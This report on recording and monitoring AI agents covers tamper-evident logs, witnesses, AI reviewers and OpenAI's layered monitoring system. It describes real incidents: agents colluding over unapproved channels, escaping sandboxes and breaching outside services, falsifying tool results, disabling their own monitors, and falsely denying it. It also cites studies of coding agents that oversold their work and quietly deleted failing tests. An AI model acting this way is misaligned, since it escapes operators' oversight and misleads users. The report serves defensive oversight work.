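A trace covers only the operations that someone has set up to be recorded. It does not capture off-channel communication, and almost any resource that one agent can change and another can read might serve as a channel. In the July incident, agents communicated through a package store that OpenAI had provided for a different purpose. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could see one another's activity in the store before any of them tried to communicate, and that they used smaller boards as well as the main one. An operator that logged only its approved messaging service would have missed all of this. Operators also need records from shared storage and networks, made separately from the transcripts, so that they can compare the two. Even when a message is logged, someone reading the log can miss its meaning.

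Agents that start other agents create a similar difficulty. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. A sub-agent that runs outside the recorded system leaves no transcript, and the log may show only the result that its parent received.

Other gaps arise where one company's system ends and another's begins. If the payment agent belonged to the bank, the employer's log would end with the request to pay, and the bank's log would start there. Chan and colleagues explain that the company running an agent can generally see everything the agent sends and receives, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The employer's log is therefore more useful for finding out why the agent made the request, and the bank's for tracing the money. An investigator needs both, but Srikumar and Nguyen found that companies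 do not share such data.

Some companies send their agents' calls through a gateway, a server that can record each call. Wang, writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, acknowledges that a gateway can record only what goes through it. It does not capture planning, searches and tools that run inside the agent's own software, or any call that takes another route.

An operator may also have recorded an event without its content. By default, software that follows the OpenTelemetry conventions stores only metadata about a call, such as its duration and the model used. One of Greptime's sample records shows a call that lasted 1.23 seconds, took in 142 tokens and produced 87. An engineer could use this to find a slow or expensive step. But if the instruction to pay the printer had only a record like this, nobody could learn which account the invoice agent had named.

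Content can be lost even when the operator means to keep it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* warns that messages may be larger than a monitoring system accepts, and lets software shorten them. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces. Such losses can be serious in an investigation. Brian Kuan, who wrote the recording tool Halo-record, points out in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that, by Hugging Face's own account of the July attack, the company could retrieve only some of the intruding agent's logs. A recorder can make losses easier to notice by numbering its entries, since a missing number shows that an entry is gone.

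### The cost of storage

Text takes up little space. A firm with 300 agents, each completing ten runs a day with one million tokens per transcript, would produce three billion tokens a day. At about four bytes per token, that is 12 gigabytes a day, or roughly 4.4 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of 2.5 US cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage, keeping a full year's transcripts would cost about $110 a month.

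Under the same assumptions, the 1,300 or so transcripts from the July investigation would take up 26 gigabytes at an average of five million tokens each. Storing them would cost 65 cents a month, whereas analysing them took $400,000 worth of model time.

Logging the full input to every model call can make storage far more expensive. The software that runs an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at each call, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds all of it. If a run consists of 200 calls and each adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, the finished transcript contains one million tokens, but the logged inputs add up to 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 100 million. The firm's annual log would then grow from 4.4 to about 440 terabytes, and its monthly bill from $110 to $11,000. The firm can avoid this by storing each message once and logging only a reference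 to it in later calls.

A database that allows fast search costs more than plain storage. At a hundred times the price per gigabyte, the firm would pay $11,000 a month to keep the compact log and $1.1 million to keep the repetitive one. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning that full logging is impractically expensive therefore seems plausible for a repetitive log in a searchable database, but much less so for compact text in ordinary storage. Images would raise the bill in either case, since a 200-kilobyte screenshot takes up as much space as 50,000 tokens of text.

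### Personal data in transcripts

Privacy is a stronger objection to full logging than storage cost. To pay one invoice, the agents in the example might read the manager's emails, the supplier's bank details and the names of everyone who approved earlier payments. OpenTelemetry warns that input and output messages are likely to contain personal information, and its conventions leave them out by default. Chan and colleagues note that an agent's log may count as personal data under the EU's data protection law, for instance if the agent could open files about identifiable people. A full log is also worth stealing, since it may contain secrets such as the private key that an agent found in July.

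An operator that records content can put it in the trace, where anyone with access to the trace can read it, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for sensitive data in live systems, because the operator can then restrict access to the content without hiding the rest of the trace. Greptime adds that the separate store can have its own retention period.

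Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how much detail a reviewer sees and how many records the reviewer can open. A researcher might receive only summary statistics, while an investigator might get a named person's records after showing an independent adjudicator a compelling need. These limits protect people's privacy, and they would work well for the missing $900, because the investigator already knows which trace to request. They work less well for misconduct that nobody suspects, because a reviewer has to search widely to find it.

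Redaction, which removes sensitive details before storage, involves a similar trade-off. If the operator automatically redacted every bank account number, it would protect its suppliers but erase the main evidence of what went wrong with the payment.

### Hashes and chains

Someone may change even a complete log after it is written. Tamper-evident logs use hashes to reveal such changes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and in a secure function even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces hashes of 256 binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

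A hash stored beside an entry gives little protection, because anyone who can change the entry can probably replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder. The software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous entry's hash, so each hash also depends on every earlier entry.

A toy function shows how this works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Multiply the previous hash by seven, add the amount of the payment in dollars, and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses zero as its previous hash. Four payments give this chain:

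| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 |
| 2 | $15 | 7 × 40 + 15 = 295 | 295 |
| 3 | $900 | 7 × 295 + 900 = 2,965 | 965 |
| 4 | $25 | 7 × 965 + 25 = 6,780 | 780 |

Suppose an employee changes the third payment from $900 to $90 and leaves the hashes alone. Anyone checking the log calculates 7 × 295 + 90 = 2,155, which gives a hash of 155. The stored hash is 965, so the check fails. If the employee replaces 965 with 155, entry 3 passes but entry 4 fails. Its hash should now be 110, because 7 × 155 + 25 = 1,110, but the log still has 780.

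Now suppose the employee deletes the $900 payment and rebuilds the chain from that point. The $25 payment becomes entry 3, and its hash becomes 090, because 7 × 295 + 25 = 2,090. The new log has three entries with the hashes 040, 295 and 090. Every calculation is correct, so someone who sees only this log cannot tell that an entry was deleted.

Rebuilding the chain would also have hidden the altered payment. The employee in the first case failed to hide it only because the last hash was still the old one. A chain is therefore useful against someone who can change only a few entries or does not know that the chain exists. By itself, it does not protect against someone who can rewrite the whole log, as the operator usually can.

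A chain also makes it awkward to delete personal data, since removing an entry breaks the link to the next one. The operator can avoid this by storing the content elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the content without changing the hashes.

### Witnesses and Merkle trees

Detecting a rebuilt chain requires evidence of the old one. A witness, a party outside the operator's control, keeps that evidence by regularly storing the number of entries in the log and the latest hash. Suppose the witness had stored "4 entries, 780" before the employee deleted the $900 payment. The rebuilt log has three entries and ends in 090, so it does not match the witness's record.

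The employee might add an invented payment of $10 to bring the number of entries back to four, but the last hash would then be 640, not 780. With the toy function, the employee could work out that a payment of $150 would give 780, but a secure function such as SHA-256 makes finding a matching entry practically impossible.

The witness's two numbers remain useful as the log grows. When the log reaches ten entries, a checker can recalculate the hashes up to entry 4 and confirm that the fourth is still 780. But entries made since the witness's last visit are unprotected. The makers of *arcaeon ledger*, another hash-chain tool, warn that someone can cut off the most recent entries and leave a log that passes every check. They advise operators to use a witness at regular intervals, and shorter intervals leave less of the log exposed.

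Neither a chain nor a witness can prove that the recorder captured every event. If the payment agent had never logged the $900 payment, the unaltered log would contain three entries ending in 090, and the witness would have stored those numbers. The company would have to find the payment in the bank's records. They also cannot prove that an entry is true, because both would preserve a false tool result as faithfully as a true one.

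Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a log of a million entries, the checker may have to recalculate nearly a million hashes. A Merkle tree makes this much faster.

For the four payments, the software hashes each entry to give A, B, C and D. It hashes A and B together, then C and D together, and then hashes those two results together to produce a single root. The witness stores the root. To prove that the $900 payment is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, the hash D, and the joint hash of A and B. The checker hashes the entry to get C, hashes C and D together, hashes the joint hash of A and B with that result, and compares the final hash with the root.

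For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A customer can confirm that the log contains an entry about its own data without seeing any other customer's entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

The web already uses Merkle trees to oversee companies that many people have to trust. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued themselves certificates for other people's sites, including Google's. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search, so website owners can look for certificates they did not request. Independent checkers can confirm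 that no entries in the logs have been changed or removed. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission.

The system works partly because browsers enforce it. Chrome and Safari reject new public certificates that lack signed promises from approved logs to include them. A certificate authority could still leave a certificate out of the logs, but an attacker would have little use for it.

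Most actions by AI agents face no such test. For example, a payment can go through whether or not it was logged. A bank could change this by refusing agents' payment requests unless they include a receipt from an independent log. Receipts would help cover actions that pass through cooperating services, but not messages that agents exchange by other routes.

Agent logs also differ from certificate logs in who can read them. Certificates are public, so website owners can look for suspicious ones themselves. Transcripts contain private material, so an outside witness will usually hold only hashes of them. With these, the witness can show that someone has changed a log, but not that the log contains evidence of misconduct.

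### Keeping the recorder out of the agents' reach

An agent that controls its own recorder can decide what enters the log, and hashes and witnesses then protect only what the agent chose to write. The recorder should therefore run on a separate system, with credentials the agent cannot obtain, and the agent should be able to call tools only through it. The recorder forwards each call to the tool and stores the result before the agent sees it.

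Computer security has long had a concept for this kind of component, the reference monitor, which must resist tampering, handle every relevant action, and be simple enough for people to verify. Handling every relevant action is especially difficult with a group of agents because it rules out any unrecorded path between them.

Separate storage alone does not keep the record accurate, because a tool that an agent has tampered with can still send the recorder a false result, as happened in July. An operator should collect results at a point the agent cannot alter, or get them from the service the tool contacts. In the invoice example, a confirmation sent directly from the bank would be better evidence than the payment agent's copy.

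The log and the witness's copy of its hashes need separate credentials. If they shared credentials, an agent that obtained them, as agents obtained those of OpenAI's security tool, could change both. An outside witness greatly reduces this risk.

If every action has to pass through the recorder, a recorder failure can also stop the agents' work. The operator must decide whether the agents should stop or continue unrecorded. Stopping seems right for agents that make payments. For an agent that summarises meetings, the operator might accept a gap in the record, provided the log shows when the gap began and ended.

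### What a current tool offers

Kuan's *halo-record* is an open-source Python package that was free in August 2026. It records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals in a hash chain. It puts the data into a standard layout before calculating each SHA-256 hash, so the order of the fields doesn't affect the hash. Anyone can check the chain without a secret key or the operator's permission. The package can also import records from OpenTelemetry and gateways, and it labels each record with its source.

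To protect privacy, it stores a hash and a redacted summary of the information sent to a tool, but not the original. This limits what an investigator can learn. In the invoice case, the company could hash the information it suspected the agent had sent and check for a match, but it could not recover an unknown account number from the hash. According to Help Net Security, the redaction looks for common patterns in secrets and personal data. It would probably catch an email address, but it could miss a remark about a colleague's illness.

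The documentation for *halo-record* acknowledges that an operator can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write them at all. The package can send the number of entries and the latest hash to a witness, but a witness run by the operator gives the operator's customers no assurance. Kuan plans to fund the project through a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in saying this, but the reasoning is sound. Even an independent witness would not reveal events that the operator never recorded.

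Without a witness, a chain held by the operator does not prove that nobody edited or reordered the entries, although the documentation claims it does. Calculating the hashes requires no secret, so an operator that can rebuild the chain after deleting an entry can also rebuild it after editing one.

The agent itself might also tamper with the record. Help Net Security describes the package as sitting inside the agent, where an agent able to change its own software might reach it. An operator could feed the package records from a gateway instead, but those records would omit any steps that don't pass through the gateway. Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers who are trying it out.

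## Reviewing more transcripts than people can read

A complete and unaltered log is useful only if somebody finds the misconduct in it. The simplest method is to read transcripts at random, but this achieves little when misconduct is rare, as the following calculation shows. The rates in this calculation and the others below are illustrative, not measured.

If one transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct, a random sample needs about 29,960 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does. This is because the probability that n transcripts are all free of misconduct is 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 when n is ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999. Dividing three by the rate of misconduct gives nearly the same answer, 30,000, and this shortcut works for any rare event.

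The firm with 300 agents, each completing ten runs a day, would have to read all 30,000 transcripts it produced over ten days. A transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 30,000 transcripts of that length would occupy more than 800 full-time staff for a year, and they could expect to find about three cases.

Reading a random sample of transcripts can still show whether misconduct is common. If reviewers read 300 and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, provided they would recognise misconduct.

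### False alarms when misconduct is rare

An AI model can read every transcript, but people then have to deal with its alerts. Two rates describe how well it performs. Recall is the share of misconduct cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

Suppose a large operator produces a million transcripts a day, of which 100 contain misconduct, and its AI reviewer has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The reviewer flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and misses the other ten. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 others, or about 1,000. Staff then have about 1,090 alerts to check, of which one in twelve is genuine. If they spend ten minutes on each, reading only the flagged passage and its surroundings, they need about 180 hours a day, the work of 23 people.

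Small changes in these rates have large effects:

| Bad transcripts per million | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 180 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 32 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1,680 |
| 20,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 18,000 | 980 | 3,160 |

When misconduct is rare, the false-positive rate determines almost all of the workload. The reviewer in the third row finds nine more cases than the one in the first, but staff have to check 9,000 more false alerts. In the last row, where misconduct is common, 95 per cent of the same reviewer's alerts are genuine.

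An operator can reduce the workload by having a slower, more careful AI reviewer check alerts before people see them. If that reviewer kept 90 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, people would receive 81 true alerts and 50 false ones, or about 22 hours of work. But the system would then miss 19 bad transcripts a day instead of ten. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both run on the same model.

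Operators need to know the real rates to choose sensibly between these designs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, recommend giving the AI reviewer a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a transcript shows a certain behaviour. People should then label transcripts that nobody used to develop the rubric and compare their labels with the reviewer's. For a rare and harmful act, such as deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise concentrating on avoiding misses, because people can easily check the few alerts. That is good advice for a study of several thousand test runs, but at a million transcripts a day it leads to the situation in the third row of the table.

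The false-positive rate is easier to measure than recall. If a reviewer clears 3,000 innocent transcripts without a false alarm, its false-positive rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. Measuring recall requires transcripts that the operator already knows to be bad, which have to come from past or staged incidents. The misconduct in those transcripts may differ from misconduct that nobody has noticed yet.

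### OpenAI's layered system

In March 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor its internal coding agents. The model read each session's reasoning and tool use after the session ended and sent suspicious cases to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). The ExploitGym runs in July did not get even this review, because OpenAI did not have its misalignment monitors switched on for them.

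OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a much larger system. Checks that take little compute cover a great deal of activity, and checks that take more compute examine only what the earlier ones pass on to them.

| Stage | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0: activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Everything the probes flag, and a random 5% of the rest |
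| Layer 1: reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use | Suspicious cases |
| Layer 2: investigating agent | The agent's whole history and the purpose of its task | Cases that still look serious |
| Layer 3: automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network records and other system data | Cases that need a person |
| People | The alerts and the evidence behind them | A decision on whether to intervene |

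A model processes text by turning it into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforming them step by step. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise patterns in the activations that tend to accompany a certain behaviour, such as deception. Probes need little extra computation because the model already calculates the activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the false alarms, which the next layer can filter out.

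Suppose an agent in a test opens a connection to an outside server. The reviewing model reads the command and the agent's reasons for it, and flags the connection. The investigating agent then checks whether the test allows outside connections and reads back through the agent's earlier work. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. If the work is sensitive, the automated investigation checks the network records to confirm whether the connection took place, and a person decides whether to stop the run.

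NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI uses separate investigating agents for security and alignment. The security agents look for incidents that may need someone to step in, such as a sandbox escape, while the alignment agents look for behaviour that researchers should study, even if it poses no immediate danger.

Comparing transcripts with network records is a sensible response to what happened in July, when agents put false tool results into their transcripts. But the comparison comes late in the process. If the reviewing model misses a falsified result, the case may never reach the comparison that could expose it.

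OpenAI includes the random 5 per cent sample because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct. If the probes missed ten bad transcripts a day, the sample would contain one of them every two days on average, and each one found would represent about 20 missed. The estimate depends on the reviewing model recognising the misconduct, so the sample cannot reveal misconduct that both the probes and the reviewing model overlook.

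OpenAI sends two kinds of activity straight to the reviewing model, without screening them with the probes first. One is reinforcement learning of its frontier (most advanced) models, which trains them by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. The other is its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit gives the sensitivity of the probes as the reason, without explaining further. The reviewing model therefore checks this activity even when a probe would have missed a problem in it. The activity includes the training runs where OpenAI's agents had earlier learned to use message boards.

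For the same activity, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn, when the agent finishes responding to a request, and each time the agent summarises its earlier work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent on a long task periodically replaces its older text with a summary. This is a good time to check because the agent can alter the summary. In September, OpenAI disclosed 27 instances in which an unreleased model had edited such summaries to disregard its normal constraints, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes. A reviewer given only the summary could not have detected what the model had left out.

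A single turn can last for hours, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That would be fast enough to interrupt something like the July attack, which unfolded over many hours, but far too slow to stop a payment.

The system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. It also covers most work by models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

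### The evidence that it works

OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop the agents well before they could reach outside services.

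The replay is weaker evidence than it first appears, because OpenAI ran it itself and no outsider has published a validation of it. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring after studying the incident, and a case the designers know well should be easier to catch than a new one. The July agents also wrote openly about their plans, which made them easier to detect.

The breach began early on 11 July, so a 30-hour margin would put the replay's alert on the evening of 9 July, about a day after agents had opened their main message board. Unless the margin was much greater, the replay detected the escape but not the unauthorised conversation that came before it. An alert is also useful only if staff act on it, and in June OpenAI's responders let the evaluation continue.

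A case in September is more convincing because it happened during live training. A model found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The alert reached people who understood it and acted on it, which did not happen in June. This is a single success, and OpenAI is the only source for it.

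The replay and the September case don't provide a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, and The Tribune doesn't report them either. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation. It tests the system by simulating attacks and auditing current internal activity. If it published the share of simulated attacks that the monitors caught and the number of false alerts per day, outsiders could repeat the calculation in the table for the real system.

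*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research staff found several new weaknesses during a three-week stress test of the system as it stood on 21 July, before the expansion. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

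### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring system during ordinary programming work. In one case, which OpenAI dates to 3 October, an employee asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from staff feedback collected on Slack, and told it not to send any messages about the task. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, the agent used this instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team.

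In the other case, on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent that was moving a program to a new system removed the program's connection to the monitor. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent did so to match existing code it was using as a template. It then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to preserve the monitoring and had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, OpenAI did not class the cases among its most severe, but it has no satisfying explanation for them. It is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and then look for justifications.

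The agents may have followed instructions too eagerly. This seems plausible for the Slack case, where the agent stretched an actual instruction and OpenAI does not describe any attempt to hide the result. It explains the Astra case less well, because no coding instruction required a false denial, although the agent could have been mistaken about what it had done. Either way, the user could not rely on the agent's report and would have had to check the code.

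OpenAI has also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This is dangerous for an operator that judges its agents by the number of alerts, because an unmonitored agent produces none and looks well behaved. The operator can detect missing runs by comparing how many started with how many reached a reviewer. It can also prevent many such cases by keeping the monitor and its settings where the agents can't edit them, as it should with the recorder. OpenAI is now making its monitoring harder for models to disable.

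### How AI reviewers go wrong

An AI reviewer that receives every transcript can still misjudge them, often because it lacks context. For example, breaking into a computer is a crime in most settings, but an agent taking a hacking test has been assigned to do it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider, so working out what the agent was told can take effort. A reviewer needs all of these instructions to decide whether the agent cheated.

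*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) illustrates the necessary preparation with logs from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Before interpreting the logs, the researchers found out what the tasks were, which tools the agents had, and what the agents knew about their situation. The agents knew they were solving cybersecurity tasks, but nobody had explicitly told them that this was an evaluation.

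Sometimes nobody has written down the context a reviewer needs. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, argues that a monitoring system can only be as good as the limits it checks against. He discusses an OpenAI agent that was compiling public data on medical spending and, when the Australian Medicare website refused it access by one route, tried another. Arora thinks a monitor should treat this pattern as a warning sign, but without a clear rule about what the agent may do after a refusal, a reviewer could just as easily see it as persistence.

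Long transcripts are another source of error. Arora expects current monitors to miss authorised tools being used for unintended purposes, and slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm. A reviewer that sees only an agent's recent conversation would struggle to notice either. OpenAI's investigating agent can read the whole history, but for most purposes it does so only after the reviewing model has found part of it suspicious.

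A reviewer may also come to see events as the agent under review does, as Wijk and colleagues noticed when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts. The October cases suggest one way this could happen. Both agents had reasoned that weakening the monitor was justified, and a reviewer reading that reasoning would have seen the justification along with the action. An operator could ask one reviewer to judge the full transcript and another to judge only the actions and permissions, then send people the cases on which the reviewers disagree.

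At least some reviewers should see an agent's reasoning, because it often reveals an intention that the actions do not. Kirgis and colleagues observe that an agent which considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same result as one that never considered it. The reasoning helps only while it remains readable and honest, which depends on how developers train their models.

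The strength of the reviewing model also matters. METR gave agents a second task to pursue alongside their assigned one, and asked another model, the monitor, to flag agents that pursued it. Detection accuracy depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). An operator therefore cannot assume that a monitor tested on this year's agents will work on next year's.

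Finally, the reviewer might be dishonest, though the evidence for this is indirect. Wijk and colleagues could not rule it out among their AI analysts, and agents doing other work sometimes make false statements about oversight, as the Astra agent did in October. A reviewer may also run on the same model as the agents it reviews. An operator can test for dishonesty by mixing known bad transcripts in with ordinary ones, using a model from another developer as a second reviewer, and having people reread some of the transcripts the AI reviewer cleared. The planted transcripts have to be realistic, because a dishonest reviewer could behave well whenever it suspected a test, and OpenAI warns that models are getting better at recognising artificial material.

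Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reviewer, because looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed piece of text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. This is their reply to the objection that AI review merely moves the problem up a level, since someone must then evaluate the reviewer. The argument is persuasive for a narrow question, such as whether an agent deleted a database, but less so for an open-ended search, such as the search for deception that at first missed the July agents' falsified tool results.

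### What AI reviewers have found

The clearest results come from studies in which people checked the AI reviewer's work. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from a test in which 13 models acted as airline customer-service agents. For tasks that almost every model failed, they gave AI reviewers the instructions, the log, the agent's answer and the official answer, and asked whether the agent had been right. They then checked each task by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 were faulty. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed correctly in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

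This finding shows that reading logs can overturn a conclusion drawn from results alone. It does not measure how well an AI reviewer detects concealment, because the faults were in the test and not in the agents' conduct. The method also relied on the high failure rate as a hint about where to look, and competent concealment would leave no such hint.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied behaviour closer to concealment. She and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that makes software for analysing transcripts, used AI reviewers to examine about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They looked for overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task complete, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a monitoring or review process without the user's permission.

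Zhang built the reviewers by giving the model Claude Fable a plain description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, having it draft a detailed rubric, and rewriting the draft by hand where necessary. For each session, the reviewer decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that decision was close, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code into a live product.

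In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, the reviewers found severe monitor evasion in 1.9 per cent of 4,990 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of 4,788. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, or reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

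The results from Transluce's own coding sessions were very different, with severe monitor evasion in 0.0 per cent of 3,671 sessions and severe overselling in 0.1 per cent of 3,627. These figures do not show that the behaviour was absent. Even if the reviewers had found no cases in 3,671 sessions, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,200, by the same rule of three. The reviewers may also have missed some cases, because Zhang designed them mainly to avoid false positives among severe cases.

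The example reviewer with 90 per cent recall would produce mostly genuine alerts at the SWE-chat rate, but mostly false ones at a rate of one bad transcript in 10,000. An operator therefore needs to measure the rate of misconduct among its own agents rather than rely on a figure from someone else's.

### The cost of AI review

Kirgis and colleagues accept that it can be prohibitively expensive to have the best models read million-token transcripts several times while people refine a rubric. They consider the cost reasonable for evaluations, because reading a few logs closely often reveals more than further test runs would. This justification applies less well to continuous monitoring, where the operator has to pay for every transcript, every day.

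Suppose an AI model can read a million tokens for one dollar, and an operator produces a million transcripts a day, each a million tokens long. Reading every transcript once would cost $1 million a day. If probes flagged 2 per cent of the transcripts and the operator added a random 5 per cent of the rest, the model would read 69,000 transcripts for $69,000. The random sample would account for $49,000 of that, which would make it tempting to cut, even though it is the operator's main check on the probes.

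Thorough investigation costs much more. The July investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript, though the transcripts were unusually long and it covered many different questions. At that price, examining all million transcripts would cost $300 million a day, while examining only the 1,090 that raised alerts in the earlier example would cost $327,000. Layered review is therefore the only affordable way to investigate anything thoroughly at this scale.

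The details of OpenAI's actual spending are not public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the company moved a lot of computing power to its new monitoring systems. Reviewing old records is also expensive. After discovering in September that its agents had gained unauthorised access to several outside websites, OpenAI began searching its stored data to find out how far the breaches went. The Indian Express puts the reported cost at more than $500,000 a day.

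### Review before or after an action

That search shows the main weakness of reviewing transcripts afterwards. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, but it cannot undo the access. But reviewing later lets the reviewer see the whole sequence of events and its consequences, and it does not delay the agents' work. The operator can also search the same records again when it learns of a new kind of misconduct.

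A reviewer can instead examine each action before it takes effect. This can prevent harm, but it slows the agents down and makes every false alarm more disruptive. If each run includes 200 tool calls and each check takes three seconds, the checks would add ten minutes to the run. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per action, 18 per cent of innocent runs would stop at least once (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The firm with 3,000 daily runs would have about 600 false stops to resolve each day, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

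The burden shrinks if the operator checks only actions it cannot reverse, such as sending a payment or publishing a file. With two of these in each run, the firm would have about six false stops a day, which would take only an hour to handle. It could review the remaining 198 actions later, since it can usually restore an edited document from a backup.

The operator has to decide in advance which actions belong in which group, and agents may find harmful uses for actions the operator considered harmless. Reading a file is easy to classify as safe, but if the file contains a password, the operator can't undo the agent's reading of it. A short delay is a compromise for some actions. If the firm held outgoing emails for 30 minutes, a reviewer that ran every 30 minutes could examine the surrounding work before the emails were sent.

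An operator can also set runs to stop automatically when an alert is serious enough. OpenAI's system can do this in critical cases before anyone has investigated, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. This limits the damage from actions already taken, but it sometimes stops harmless work.

How much an operator needs to review actions in advance depends on what its agents can reach. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and relies heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Most mistakes there affect only machines that the company can reset, so review within half an hour may be good enough. Once customers use a model, its actions affect other people's systems. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage from the model's safety documentation, according to which OpenAI values monitoring of large-scale use by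 outsiders mainly for visibility, and depends on the model's alignment to prevent harm.

Checking actions in advance is also less useful when several agents divide the work. One agent may collect passwords for a legitimate reason, another may test a connection, and a third may upload a file. A reviewer that examines each request separately could approve all three.

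## Finding misconduct shared among several agents

Dividing work among agents can also hide misconduct from a reviewer who reads the transcripts afterwards. Suppose a company lets its agents pay up to $1,000 without a manager's approval. A supplier bills $2,700 for a job, and three agents each pay $900 of it. Each transcript shows a permitted payment to a genuine supplier, so a reviewer who reads them separately would pass all three, even though the company has paid $2,700 without the required approval. To notice this, the reviewer has to group the payments by invoice and add them up.

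The payments do not show how the split came about. One agent may have proposed it in a message, and the others may have accepted. Idowu and colleagues call this explicit collusion. A reviewer can find the messages if the operator recorded the channel.

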